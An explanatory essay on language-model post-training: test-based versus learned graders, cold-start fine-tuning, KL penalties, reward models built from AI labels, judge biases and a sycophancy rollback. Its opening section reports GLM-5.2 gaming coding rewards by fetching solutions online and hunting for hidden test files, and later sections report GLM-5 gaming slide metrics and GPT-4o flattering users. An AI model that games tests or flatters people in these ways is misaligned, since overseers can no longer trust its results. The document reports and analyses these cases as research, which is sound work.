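Replacing a learned grader with tests changes what a policy can exploit. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* relays an account from Zhipu AI (Z.ai) of how GLM-5.2 cheated during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model downloaded solutions from GitHub, searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, and chained commands to find secret test cases and feed them into its solution. It cheated more often than GLM-5.1 did.

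A pass-or-fail reward can make such behavior spread quickly. Suppose 5 percent of attempts cheat by looking for the solution and pass 90 percent of the time, while honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235, so the average advantage is +0.665 for cheating and −0.035 for honest work. Training then strongly reinforces cheating, even though it is rare, and slightly discourages honest attempts.

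Z.ai added a two-stage safeguard. A rule-based filter flags suspicious actions, and a language model then judges the intent behind them. If the model finds cheating, the system blocks that action, returns a dummy response and lets the attempt continue, because ending it could have destabilized training. If blocked attempts then pass as often as honest ones, cheating no longer has an advantage in the example above.

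The language model here is a learned grader of conduct, while the tests still determine whether the code works. It can misjudge intent, and cheating that the filter misses never reaches it. Z.ai also uses rules and a language model when it evaluates finished models. *GLM-5.3* lists this combination as a safeguard against unauthorized downloads in a benchmark where the tested model builds a code repository, because the same shortcuts could inflate a published score.

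Z.ai used agents to build GLM-5.3's training environments and, for some tasks, the graders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution. A grader's verdict counted only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. This test catches graders that accept or reject everything, but not necessarily those that accept a plausible, finished solution with a subtle error.

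Labs can also fix a flawed automatic check without adding a learned judge. Z.ai trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides, using rules about properties such as the size and position of page elements. The model learned to cut off content that was too long and to manipulate spacing, which satisfied the measurements without improving the slides. Z.ai closed these loopholes by changing the software that rendered and measured each slide. After the full slide-training process, the share of pages with the correct 16:9 shape rose from 40 to 92 percent. People preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5 percent of comparisons.

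### Wider tasks or a hidden grading problem?

Learned graders may have returned because labs began training on more kinds of tasks, or because automatic checks had only hidden the grading problem. If the first explanation is right, labs will keep automatic checks for the old tasks and use learned graders for new ones, but if the second is right, they will go back to learned graders for the old tasks too.

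| Model | Tasks with checkable results | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Rules and tests | Two conventional reward models |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) | – | Proof verifier and meta-verifier |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Rules | Generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Right-or-wrong verdicts from judge models or evaluation systems | Rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models |
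| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | Rules and tests | The policy as generative reward model |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Tests, with a filter and a judge to block cheating | – |

DeepSeek's general-purpose models fit the first reading. From R1 to V4, rules scored checkable tasks and a learned grader scored most of the others. The main change was that generative reward models replaced conventional ones. Much of the apparent return of learned graders therefore comes from treating R1-Zero, an experiment on reasoning tasks, as a complete recipe.

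The proof verifier is the best evidence for the second reading. Final-answer rewards had brought models close to perfect scores on contests such as AIME without teaching them to write or recognize valid proofs. That weakness became important once DeepSeek wanted proofs, but a lab that needs only the correct number could still reasonably ignore it.

GLM-5.2 supports both readings. Z.ai had to add a learned judge even though the tasks had automatic tests. But the tasks had also changed. R1-Zero's contest programs only had to pass tests in a compiler, while GLM-5.2 had tools it could use to fetch solutions and search for hidden files, which made the same kind of test less trustworthy.

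Even a simple check depends on earlier judgments, because someone has to supply the reference answer, write the tests and decide that passing them is the goal. This fits the explanation that the reward model's function moved elsewhere. Most of that judgment is finished before training starts for a well-defined mathematics problem, whereas a grader scoring essays has to judge each response individually.

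Exact answer checks have therefore lasted in mathematics. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and a model can do little to exploit a comparison of two numbers. DeepSeek has also extended automatic checks to new tasks. For V3.2, it generated 4,417 agent tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify, such as planning a trip within detailed constraints. An agent wrote a solution and a checking program for each task, then revised both until the solution passed.

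Automatic checks can take over the final decision from a learned grader. On the 2025 Putnam problems, DeepSeek had V4 write proofs in ordinary language, then assess and filter them itself. Guided by the remaining proofs, an agent wrote formal versions, and a strict proof checker determined which ones counted. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a score of 120 out of 120.

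## Skipping supervised training and the pull toward a reference model

R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experiment with automatic rewards, also skipped supervised fine-tuning. That stage normally determines where reinforcement learning starts, and the reference model then limits how far the policy can move. Researchers have removed both components and later partly restored them.

### Reinforcement learning from the base model

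DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the lab skipped supervised training because human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so imitating them might limit what a model discovers. DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to reason first and then answer. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses per question. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to about 65,000 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

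R1-Zero finished training with 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, or 86.7 with majority voting. An early summary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives the score without voting as 71.0, so the published figure has changed. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common during training.

V3-Base was already fairly capable, with an initial AIME score of 15.6 percent. If it had that success rate on every problem, 93 percent of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one correct response to reinforce. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining text included many reasoning traces, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The model had therefore already been trained on some of what a supervised stage would teach.

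R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one response. The model was also weak at writing and at following instructions, which its rewards did not cover.

### What R1's starting examples changed

For R1, DeepSeek restored a small supervised stage, or *cold start*, with thousands of examples. It built them mostly from R1-Zero's own output:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable.
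2. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
3. A language model rewrote more solutions in that style and translated the reasoning into the language of the question.
4. People checked the results.

DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on these examples for two or three passes before starting reinforcement learning. The table gives scores at four points.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After starting examples | After reasoning-focused reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
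|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

The second column describes V3-Base after fine-tuning, not a later version of R1-Zero, so its lower AIME score (59.0, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9) doesn't mean that the examples damaged a trained model. The examples raised the base model's score from 15.6 to 59.0, most of the way to R1-Zero's, but only because R1-Zero had already found the solutions.

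The supervised examples mainly improved instruction following, chat quality and programming. R1-Zero still beat the final R1 on CNMO and GPQA. Starting with supervised training may have limited R1's exploration, as DeepSeek had feared, but the two models also differed in other ways. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced programming scores in a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model. It also used less compute to train R1 (41,000 GPU-hours) than R1-Zero (101,000).

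DeepSeek now calls its motive for the cold start "primarily product-driven". *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes an earlier explanation in which DeepSeek gave two reasons, readability and better performance. The scores support the readability reason more consistently than the performance one.

### The supervised stage in later recipes

Later recipes have mostly kept a supervised stage. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek used a cold start to teach the model to combine reasoning and tool use in one response, and it fine-tuned each of V4's specialists before reinforcement learning. Z.ai also fine-tuned GLM-5 first. It left mistakes in the example solutions but excluded them from the loss, so the model learned to correct errors without learning to make them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two separate reinforcement learning runs, each starting from its own fine-tuned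 model. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is an exception, because its listed stages begin with reinforcement learning.

Models that use tools have a concrete need for examples, because an invalid tool call can make an attempt fail however well the model reasons. *ReasonSTL* (2026), about a model that translates ordinary language into formal logic, used a single pass of supervised training so that early rollouts would contain readable output and valid tool calls.

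*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) argues more generally that if the student in on-policy distillation almost never writes anything the teacher would write, a few rare samples carry nearly all the weight and the gradients become unstable. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of producing no success in 1,000 rollouts. If a cold start raises the rate to one in 20, those rollouts contain about 50 successes. R1-Zero didn't face this problem on mathematics, because V3-Base already succeeded often enough.

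### What the KL penalty prevents

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the KL penalty keeps a policy from exploiting errors in a reward model, but the penalty does not identify those errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in what direction.

Suppose the reference model cheats on 1 percent of its attempts. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.05 from it can cheat on at most about 5.5 percent of attempts, and a policy with a divergence of 1 can cheat on at most about 36 percent. The same limits apply to an excellent strategy that the reference uses 1 percent of the time. The KL penalty therefore helps when the reference behaves well and the reward is unreliable, but hurts when the reward is reliable and the reference rarely uses the best strategies.

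A penalty for moving away from the reference model can also reduce the damage when training goes wrong. In *Where to Look* (2026), an agent explored a scene to find a target viewpoint and succeeded 24.8 percent of the time after supervised training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO lowered its success rate to 15.0 percent with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and to 9.4 percent with a weaker one of 0.01. The stronger penalty preserved more of the original skill, but skipping GRPO would have preserved all of it.

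The penalty can also discourage long responses. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token, so the total grows with length. If each token adds 0.25 to the log ratio and the coefficient is 0.001, a 500-token response loses 0.125 points and a 20,000-token response loses 5, while a correct answer might earn only 1. GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss and averages it over tokens, which avoids this pressure toward short responses.

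### DAPO's case for removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty. The paper argues in one paragraph that RLHF should improve the policy without moving it far from the initial model, but that a model learning long reasoning can move very far from it, so the restriction is "not necessary". DAPO also used exact answer checks, so it had less need for protection against errors in a learned reward model.

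The DAPO paper does not test the effect of removing the penalty. It starts with standard GRPO, which scores 30 percent on AIME, and reaches 50 percent by adding five other changes one after another. DeepSeek had reached 47 percent from the same Qwen2.5-32B base model with a penalty of 0.001, and DAPO scored higher in half as many steps. This shows that good results are possible without the penalty, but the two recipes differed in too many other ways to show that removing it helped.

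DAPO also raised PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster. The aim was to prevent *entropy collapse*, in which the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens and its responses become almost identical. That leaves GRPO few differences between responses to learn from.

### ProRL and the moving reference

Nvidia restored the penalty in ProRL, its work on prolonged reinforcement learning. *BroRL* (2025) credits ProRL with showing that longer training can extend a model's reasoning abilities. Nvidia's report *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's responses, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in five domains. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours.

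The penalty coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's. When progress stalled or scores fell, the team performed a *hard reset*, replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clearing the optimizer's running averages. The team had found that without resets, the penalty could dominate the loss and leave little room for further learning.

Two experiments support the design:

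- Without a penalty, standard GRPO's entropy fell sharply early in training. The small penalty reduced this problem, but so did DAPO's higher clipping limit and a bonus for keeping entropy near a target. Nvidia combined the penalty with the higher limit.
- When the team simply extended the first run, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a hard reset, training continued with the same settings and scores improved again.

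The second result supports resets rather than the penalty itself, because the first run already had a penalty and still declined. Nvidia reset the optimizer at the same time, so either change could have caused the recovery. The finished model improved on its starting point by 14.7 percent in mathematics and 13.9 percent in coding, but the report contains no equally long run without a penalty.

Resets make the restored reference model different from the one in InstructGPT, because the penalty now limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go. In the earlier example, the reference gives response A a probability of 0.2, A earns one point more than B, and β is 1, so the best policy gives A a probability of 0.40. If training reaches that policy and then uses it as the new reference, the next optimum is 0.65, and the one after that is 0.83. Three rounds at β = 1 have the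 same optimum as one round at β = 1/3.

Moving away from the original reference model slowly, through repeated resets, can be safer than using a weak penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a weaker fixed penalty and with a penalty that shrank over time. Resets worked best, even though the shrinking penalty had the same theoretical optimum at each stage. The paper suggests that each new reference keeps the policy near responses the reward model still scores accurately.

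DeepSeek used a moving reference for reasoning models before Nvidia did. It replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, because a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. DeepSeek skipped supervised training for R1-Zero but kept a penalty for diverging from this moving reference.

### Errors in the penalty itself

Some of the penalty's poor reputation may come from how recipes compute it. GRPO estimates the divergence from sampled tokens with this formula, where x is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's:

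estimate = x − log x − 1

The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient does not match that of the intended divergence. Each sampled token's gradient has a weight of 1 − x, where x is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.005, x is 100 and the weight is −99, which pushes the policy very strongly to make the token more likely again. DeepSeek corrected this for V3.2, and with fresh samples the weight becomes −log x, or −4.6 in this example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the old version produced noisy updates and unstable training.

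*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several versions of the penalty that pulls a model toward the reference. A 4-billion-parameter model, trained on a number puzzle with rollouts from outdated policies, was stable with two versions of the penalty. Training was unstable with two others and with no penalty. One of the unstable versions put the plain log ratio in the loss. Its gradient for each sampled token is ∇ log π, which averages to zero, so it adds noise but no pull toward the reference. Subtracting the same log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, and this version performed best overall.

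A lab that found the penalty useless may therefore have tested a faulty version of it. The experiment also gives a reason to keep the penalty in asynchronous training, where rollouts are often out of date.

### The reference model in recent recipes

DeepSeek adjusts the penalty to the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics, but gives no scores. *DeepSeek-V4* still mentions reference models but does not state the penalty's coefficient.

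Z.ai removed the KL penalty from GLM-5's reasoning stage to speed up improvement, then brought back the pull toward earlier behavior in a separate, final distillation stage. *GLM-5* describes this stage as a way to recover skills from earlier stages, with the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers. Each token's advantage is the log ratio used in single-token distillation, which amounts to using the KL penalty as the entire reward, with the teacher as the reference model.

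Limited memory can also be a reason to drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, omitted it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of the two processors available.

### Preference training without a reference: ORPO and SimPO

DPO also needs a reference model, and two methods from 2024 remove it. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), by Hong, Lee and Thorne, combines imitation and preference learning in one loss, so it needs no separate supervised stage either:

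loss = −log p(preferred) − λ log σ( log[ odds(preferred) / odds(rejected) ] )

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, and the odds are p / (1 − p). If p is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67. The preference term is then 0.51, and weighting it by λ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.05. The imitation term adds 0.69 to the loss, so it is much larger.

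The stability comes from the imitation term, which discourages the decline in the probability of preferred responses that DPO allows. Halving p for the preferred response from 0.5 to 0.25 raises this term from 0.69 to 1.39.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), by Meng, Xia and Chen, keeps the supervised stage but compares average log probabilities per token:

loss = −log σ( β × average for preferred − β × average for rejected − γ )

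SimPO's averaging over tokens replaces one function of the reference model, which is to correct for response length. A long response has a low total probability under almost any model. DPO's log ratio largely cancels this effect because the reference also gives the response a low probability. Without a reference, the total would mostly reflect length, so SimPO divides the total log probability by the number of tokens.

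The other addition is γ, a target margin. Suppose the averages are −0.8 and −1.0, β is 2 and γ is 1. The gap in scores is 0.4, which is below the target, so the pair's update has a weight of 0.65 instead of the 0.40 it would have without the margin. The margin makes training separate the responses further, but it doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's policies stayed fairly close to the starting model even without a reference model. They attributed this to small learning rates, varied preference data and the natural robustness of language models. They also reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. But in the comparison of DPO variants described earlier, SimPO's ranking changed sharply with model size, so its substitutes for the reference model may not work equally well at every size.

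### Changed needs, substitutes or redundancy?

Labs brought back the supervised stage mainly because they wanted more than correct answers. R1-Zero's scores in mathematics and science show that a strong base model can learn to reason without this stage, but examples are an efficient way to teach a model to write readable answers and make valid tool calls. The changed-conditions explanation fits well here. The stage also returned in a new form, since a model rather than people generated most of R1's starting examples.

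The reference model's record is more mixed, partly because recipes differ in several settings at once:

| Recipe | Starting model | KL coefficient | Clipping range | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first reinforcement learning stage | Fine-tuned | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps | Up to 11, no lower limit | 0.000003 |
| DAPO | Base | None | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.000001 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Fine-tuned | 0.0001, with occasional resets | 0.8 to 1.4 | 0.000002 |
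| GLM-5, reasoning stage | Fine-tuned | None | 0.8 to 1.28 | Not stated |

Nvidia suggests that removing the penalty suits base models, but that a fine-tuned model has good behavior worth protecting. DAPO and *Scaling Up RL* fit that rule, but GLM-5 and JustRL do not. JustRL is a simple recipe that succeeded without the penalty on small models that had already gone through supervised training.

Clipping can partly replace the penalty for moving away from the reference model. R1 combined a very loose clip with a penalty, whereas DAPO and GLM-5 used a tight clip and no penalty. In Nvidia's entropy experiment, a higher clipping limit and a small penalty both reduced the same problem, which directly supports this reading. But clipping compares the policy only with its version at the start of the batch, so it cannot stop many small steps from adding up to a large change. GLM-5 needed a separate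 stage to repair that kind of drift. Small learning rates may also help, but they were not tested as a substitute in any of these reinforcement learning recipes.

The evidence for real redundancy is therefore strongest in mathematics with exact answer checks, fresh rollouts and no need to preserve other skills. The evidence on run length is weaker, because R1-Zero and ProRL both used moving references in long runs but neither project published a matching run without a penalty.

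## Replacing human labels with AI judgments

In post-training, people specify the goals, supply labels (example responses and comparisons), and check how the finished model behaves. Labeling takes the most routine work, since RLHF needs tens of thousands of labels and a lab may need new ones whenever its goals change. Since 2022, language models have taken over much of the labeling, but people still play a large part in specifying goals and checking behavior.

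### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Anthropic's previous assistant often dodged sensitive subjects, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The new method starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In the first stage, this model corrects its own answers:

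1. The model responds to a prompt that invites harm, such as a request for help hacking a neighbor's wifi.
2. It critiques its response in light of a written principle, which the system draws at random from a list of 16.
3. It rewrites the response. Steps 2 and 3 run four times.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful responses.

In the second stage, AI comparisons replace human ones:

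1. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a harmful prompt.
2. A second model reads both responses and a principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which response is less harmful.
3. Anthropic trains a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

The team trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones, so people still supplied 43 percent of the data. The team used the second model's probabilities as labels, which worked much better than using its plain choices. However, when that model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent, so the team limited them to between 40 and 60 percent. Like the softer preference labels described earlier, this limit kept training from widening the score gaps indefinitely.

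Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But these crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels for the rival models came from earlier workers who had no such instruction. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from the AI being a better judge.

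Too much training made the models preachy. They scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic reduced this by rewriting the principles, whereas a lab that relied on human labels might have had to collect new labels. People still supervised the models, but they now wrote principles instead of labeling answers. Bai and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to remove human supervision entirely". They had picked the principles in an ad hoc way and thought a wider group should redevelop them.

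In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, because models can misapply unexplained rules in situations nobody anticipated. Its Claude models use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments while writing the document. The company still uses AI labels, but the human-written text that guides them has grown. The announcement gives no figure for the human comparisons that remain.

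### AI feedback against human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, isolated the effect of who supplies the labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The researchers trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on comparisons labeled by PaLM 2 Large, a language model, and used each to train a much smaller policy. Human evaluators then ranked the responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named method won.

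| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback against supervised fine-tuning only | 73 | 64 |
| AI feedback against supervised fine-tuning only | 71 | 63 |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50 | 52 |
| AI scores without a reward model, against supervised fine-tuning only | 74 | 66 |

None of the differences between human and AI feedback in the table was statistically significant. In a separate test, evaluators rated 88 percent of responses harmless after AI feedback, 76 percent after human feedback and 64 percent after supervised fine-tuning alone. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

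The order of two responses affected the labeler's choice, especially when the labeler was a smaller model. Lee and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If the labeler gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label is 0.7.

When the team used a labeler of the policy's own size for summaries, the policy still beat supervised fine-tuning 68 percent of the time, which suggests that the gains don't just come from a large labeler passing its skills on to a small policy. For the last row of the table, the labeler scored each response from 1 to 10 during training, which also removed the reward model. For helpful dialogue, that labeler was the same model as the starting policy.

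These results cover short summaries and everyday conversation, which ordinary evaluators can judge. They say little about work that takes professional training to assess.

### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept human-written answers but used only 1,000 of them, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They hypothesized that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, so post-training mainly teaches it a style. They chose 750 question-and-answer pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 more, and took 50 from an existing set of tasks. From Stack Exchange they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length that avoided the first person.

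LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these examples. People compared its responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. LIMA won or tied 65 percent of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 58 percent against Google's Bard, 46 percent against Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore won outright in 57 percent of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA's training data included 13 examples about harmful requests. The model gave unsafe responses to four of ten malicious test prompts.

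LIMA reduced the number of labels it needed by applying more judgment to each one. In a test with a smaller model, training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style produced a helpfulness score half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than training on unfiltered answers.

LIMA's larger claim did not hold up. Two months after the paper, Meta released Llama 2, which used more than a million human annotations. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but points out that gains on chat tests do not always carry over to harder abilities. Reinforcement learning has since taught base models to reason through mathematics problems, which is more than a change of style. Small curated sets remained useful for preparing a model for reinforcement learning, as in DeepSeek's cold start for R1.

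### Models that reward themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) went further in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and let a model judge its own training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. Each round then followed iterative DPO, with the model itself in place of a reward model. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each response three times on a five-point scale, and the team averaged the grades. The improved model from each round both wrote and judged the responses in the next.

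The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 9.9 percent before the first round to 15.4 percent after one and 20.4 percent after two. Its agreement with human rankings also improved, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not. Yuan and colleagues therefore concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They expected the gains to level off with more rounds.

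"Self-Rewarding Language Models" used more human input than its title suggests. The grading examples came from human rankings, and the new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences.

Later experiments ran longer. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) followed an agent through eight rounds of self-training on image tasks. Most scores peaked in round five or six. On one mathematics test, accuracy fell from 27.3 percent in round five to 23.7 percent in round eight. The system kept only questions on which its answers agreed, but the quality of the training questions still fell from 68.5 to 43.6 percent. The developers blame this drop in quality for the lower scores.

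Something other than a bad judge may also cause this rise and fall. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports the same pattern over five rounds for two older methods, STaR and ReST-EM, which keep only solutions that reach a known correct answer. The suggested reason is that easy problems come to dominate the data. A method that collected more hard problems kept improving, though by less each round.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated rounds of self-rewarding training, but they assume a simplified reward. That reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its own response, so it measures confidence. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wrong answer and 0.3 to the right one, the wrong answer earns 0.69 more. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies the verifier as the bottleneck, because self-training fails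 once bad data gets past it.

### What AI judges get wrong

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists typical sizes for three biases: 5 to 15 percent for a response's position, 10 to 20 percent for its length, and 10 to 25 percent for a judge's preference for its own model family. Judges also reward a confident tone when the content is wrong. Randomizing the order of responses deals with position bias, but the other biases are harder to remove.

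Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For each answer, the team compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. If a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it 3.2 on average, the bias is +1.2. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing better answers does not by itself raise a model's bias score.

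All eight models favored their own answers, with an average bias of +1.22 places. The bias persisted when the team removed the grading rubric, and it was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. No doctors ranked the answers, so the study can't show which judge was right about any given answer.

Self-preference was much weaker in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where large models judged the work of smaller models from their own families. Two judges favored these smaller models by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more than other judges did, and a third favored them by 2.8 points less.

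A model's fixed preference for its own writing matters less in training than in comparisons between models. When the policy grades itself under GRPO, adding half a point to every response raises the group average equally, so the advantages don't change. A bias does damage when it raises some scores within a group more than others, as a preference for length does. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long responses scored well even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

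### Dividing comparisons between people and models

Collecting more AI labels reduces noise but doesn't remove the AI judge's bias, a limitation shared by value functions that bootstrap. A small number of human labels can reveal that bias. For example, if the judge agrees with people on 75 percent of comparisons, a random sample of 400 human labels measures that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

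Lee and colleagues saw no gain from combining human and AI labels, compared with human labels alone, but thought other ways of combining them might work. Later projects divided the work more carefully:

- *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, trains a router that sends each comparison either to a person or to a model, depending on where human judgment is likely to help most.
- For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers looked up similar pairs that people had already labeled and showed these to several language models before each decision. They then combined the models' votes, and checked every round against a separate set of human labels.
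- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, describes work that proves when a small amount of good human data can correct a large number of biased AI labels.

In all three, people label fewer pairs, and their labels either go where models are weakest or guide and correct the models' judgments.

### Experts who write the criteria

Labs have also brought people back to write grading rubrics. A human comparison applies to only one pair of responses, whereas a model can use a rubric to grade every response to a prompt throughout training. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, shows how much work writing rubrics can take. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build it, and it contains 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each.

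An industry now supplies this labor. *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes hundreds of contractors at the company Mercor who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and then detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. One task took hours. The feature attributes the demand to the success of automatic checks in programming. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such checks, so AI companies pay professionals to define good work. About 30,000 people work through Mercor each week.

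Fortune (2026) reports average pay of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives a much higher rate for some lawyers. Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese outlet citing The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70 percent in a year, with about 91 percent coming from companies that build AI models. These sums also cover evaluating finished models, so they don't show how much expert work goes into training.

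Models can also write rubrics, though evidence of the rubrics' quality is mixed. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), policies did better when the rubric-writing model could see a reference answer. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics models wrote without examples shared little wording with human ones and matched their meaning only moderately. Rubrics from models fine-tuned on human rubrics were closer in wording.

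*Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports 92.7 percent consistency between medical experts and a model trained to write rubrics. However, the experts chose their rubrics from candidates that a model-based pipeline generated, and GPT-4.1 scored the match. Experts who wrote their own rubrics might have included criteria that were missing from the candidates.

### The April 2025 sycophancy rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

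OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

Even a small weight on user ratings can be enough to make the reward favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.7. If ratings make up 20 percent of the reward, the honest response scores higher, 0.56 to 0.54. At 30 percent, the flattering one scores higher by the same amount.

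OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to miss a fault that those ratings encouraged. Some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later decided to give hands-on testing more weight and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when test results are good.

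The case doesn't show that human labels are better than AI labels. User ratings, which come from humans, helped cause the fault, and the people who came closest to catching it were testing the model before release, not labeling outputs.

### Which human inputs labs removed

| Method | Goals | Labels | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles by researchers | AI for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Crowdworkers |
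| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Researchers' instructions to the labeler | AI | Human evaluators |
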